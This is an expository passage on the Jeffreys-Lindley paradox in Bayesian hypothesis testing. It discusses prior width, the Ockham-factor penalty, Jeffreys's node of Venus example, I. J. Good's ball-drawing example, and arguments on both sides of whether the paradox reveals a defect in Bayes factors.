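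Other methods compare the models by how well they predict after seeing data. Leave-one-out prediction multiplies the probabilities of each observation given all the others, and c cancels from every term. In this example the odds for no effect are about exp(1 − z²/2), whatever the sample size. They are highest when the estimate is exactly zero, and even then they are only about e, or 2.7 to 1, so the method can never establish that an effect is absent. Murray Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior. Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, reject it because it uses the data twice, first to form the posterior and then to test it.

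Bartlett suggested narrowing the prior as the sample grows, arguing that researchers who expect small effects collect more data. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that people also run large studies because they have the money or because the data are easy to get. They object mainly that the alternative comes to resemble the null model, so the data can never strongly support the null. Under Van Zwet's default prior, which narrows in the same way, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is at most √2.

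### A correct penalty or a defect

Jeffreys thought the growing support for zero was right. If an effect could lie anywhere in a range of length m, the chance that it falls within one standard error of zero is only 2s/m. An estimate that close to zero is expected under the null model but would be a remarkable coincidence under the alternative. Some value in the alternative's range will always match the data, but the analyst picks that value after seeing the data, and averaging over the prior accounts for this selection. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, calls s/A the Ockham factor because it penalises a model that specifies its parameter imprecisely.

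Jeffreys's example was the motion of the node of Venus, the point where the planet's orbit crosses a reference plane. The 12,319 observations showed an anomaly of 3.5 standard errors, which, if real, would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. The p-value was 0.0004, but Jeffreys's Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no anomaly. He noted that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had also attributed the anomaly to chance.

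I. J. Good devised an example that doesn't depend on the width of a prior, and Wagenmakers and Ly give a small version of it. A bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Drawing 19,000 times with replacement gives 9,690 white balls, or 51%, with a p-value of 0.006. The data are about 10¹³⁵ times less probable under the nearest alternative, six white balls. A small p-value in a large sample can therefore accompany overwhelming support for the null if the alternatives predict noticeably different results.

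Robert adds that z doesn't stay fixed as the sample grows if the effect is real. In the example with 16,818 observations, z = 1.96 means an estimate of 0.015 standard deviations. A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would give a z of about 13, and both methods would reject zero. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) shows that the threshold for z that minimises the overall risk of error grows like √(log n), so any fixed threshold eventually becomes too lax.

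On the opposite reading, the paradox reveals a defect in Bayes factors. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) argues that the size of a Bayes factor doesn't measure the strength of evidence, since a more diffuse prior raises the support for the null without any new data. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that two analysts with the same data, and priors that differ only in width, can even reach opposite conclusions at realistic sample sizes. At z = 2.5, a prior with a standard deviation of 10 standard errors gives odds of 2.2 to 1 for an effect, and a prior with a standard deviation of 50 standard errors gives 2.2 to 1 against.

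Wagenmakers and Ly show that the conflict arises whenever the null model's prior is more concentrated around zero than the alternative's, so it doesn't require the exact zero in the null hypothesis that some blame. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the exact zero with an interval around zero allows a single prior, even an improper one, to cover both hypotheses. But a flat prior on the whole line then gives infinite prior odds against the interval.

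Jeffreys's argument justifies the penalty only when someone believes that effects could be anywhere in the range, because the penalty then falls on a theory that predicted the data badly. For the attractive-parents data, the unit-information prior gives 2.9 to 1 in favour of no difference. Gelman and colleagues' prior, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, gives 1.06 to 1 in favour of a difference, so the 2.9 to 1 is evidence only against differences that nobody familiar with birth records would have proposed.
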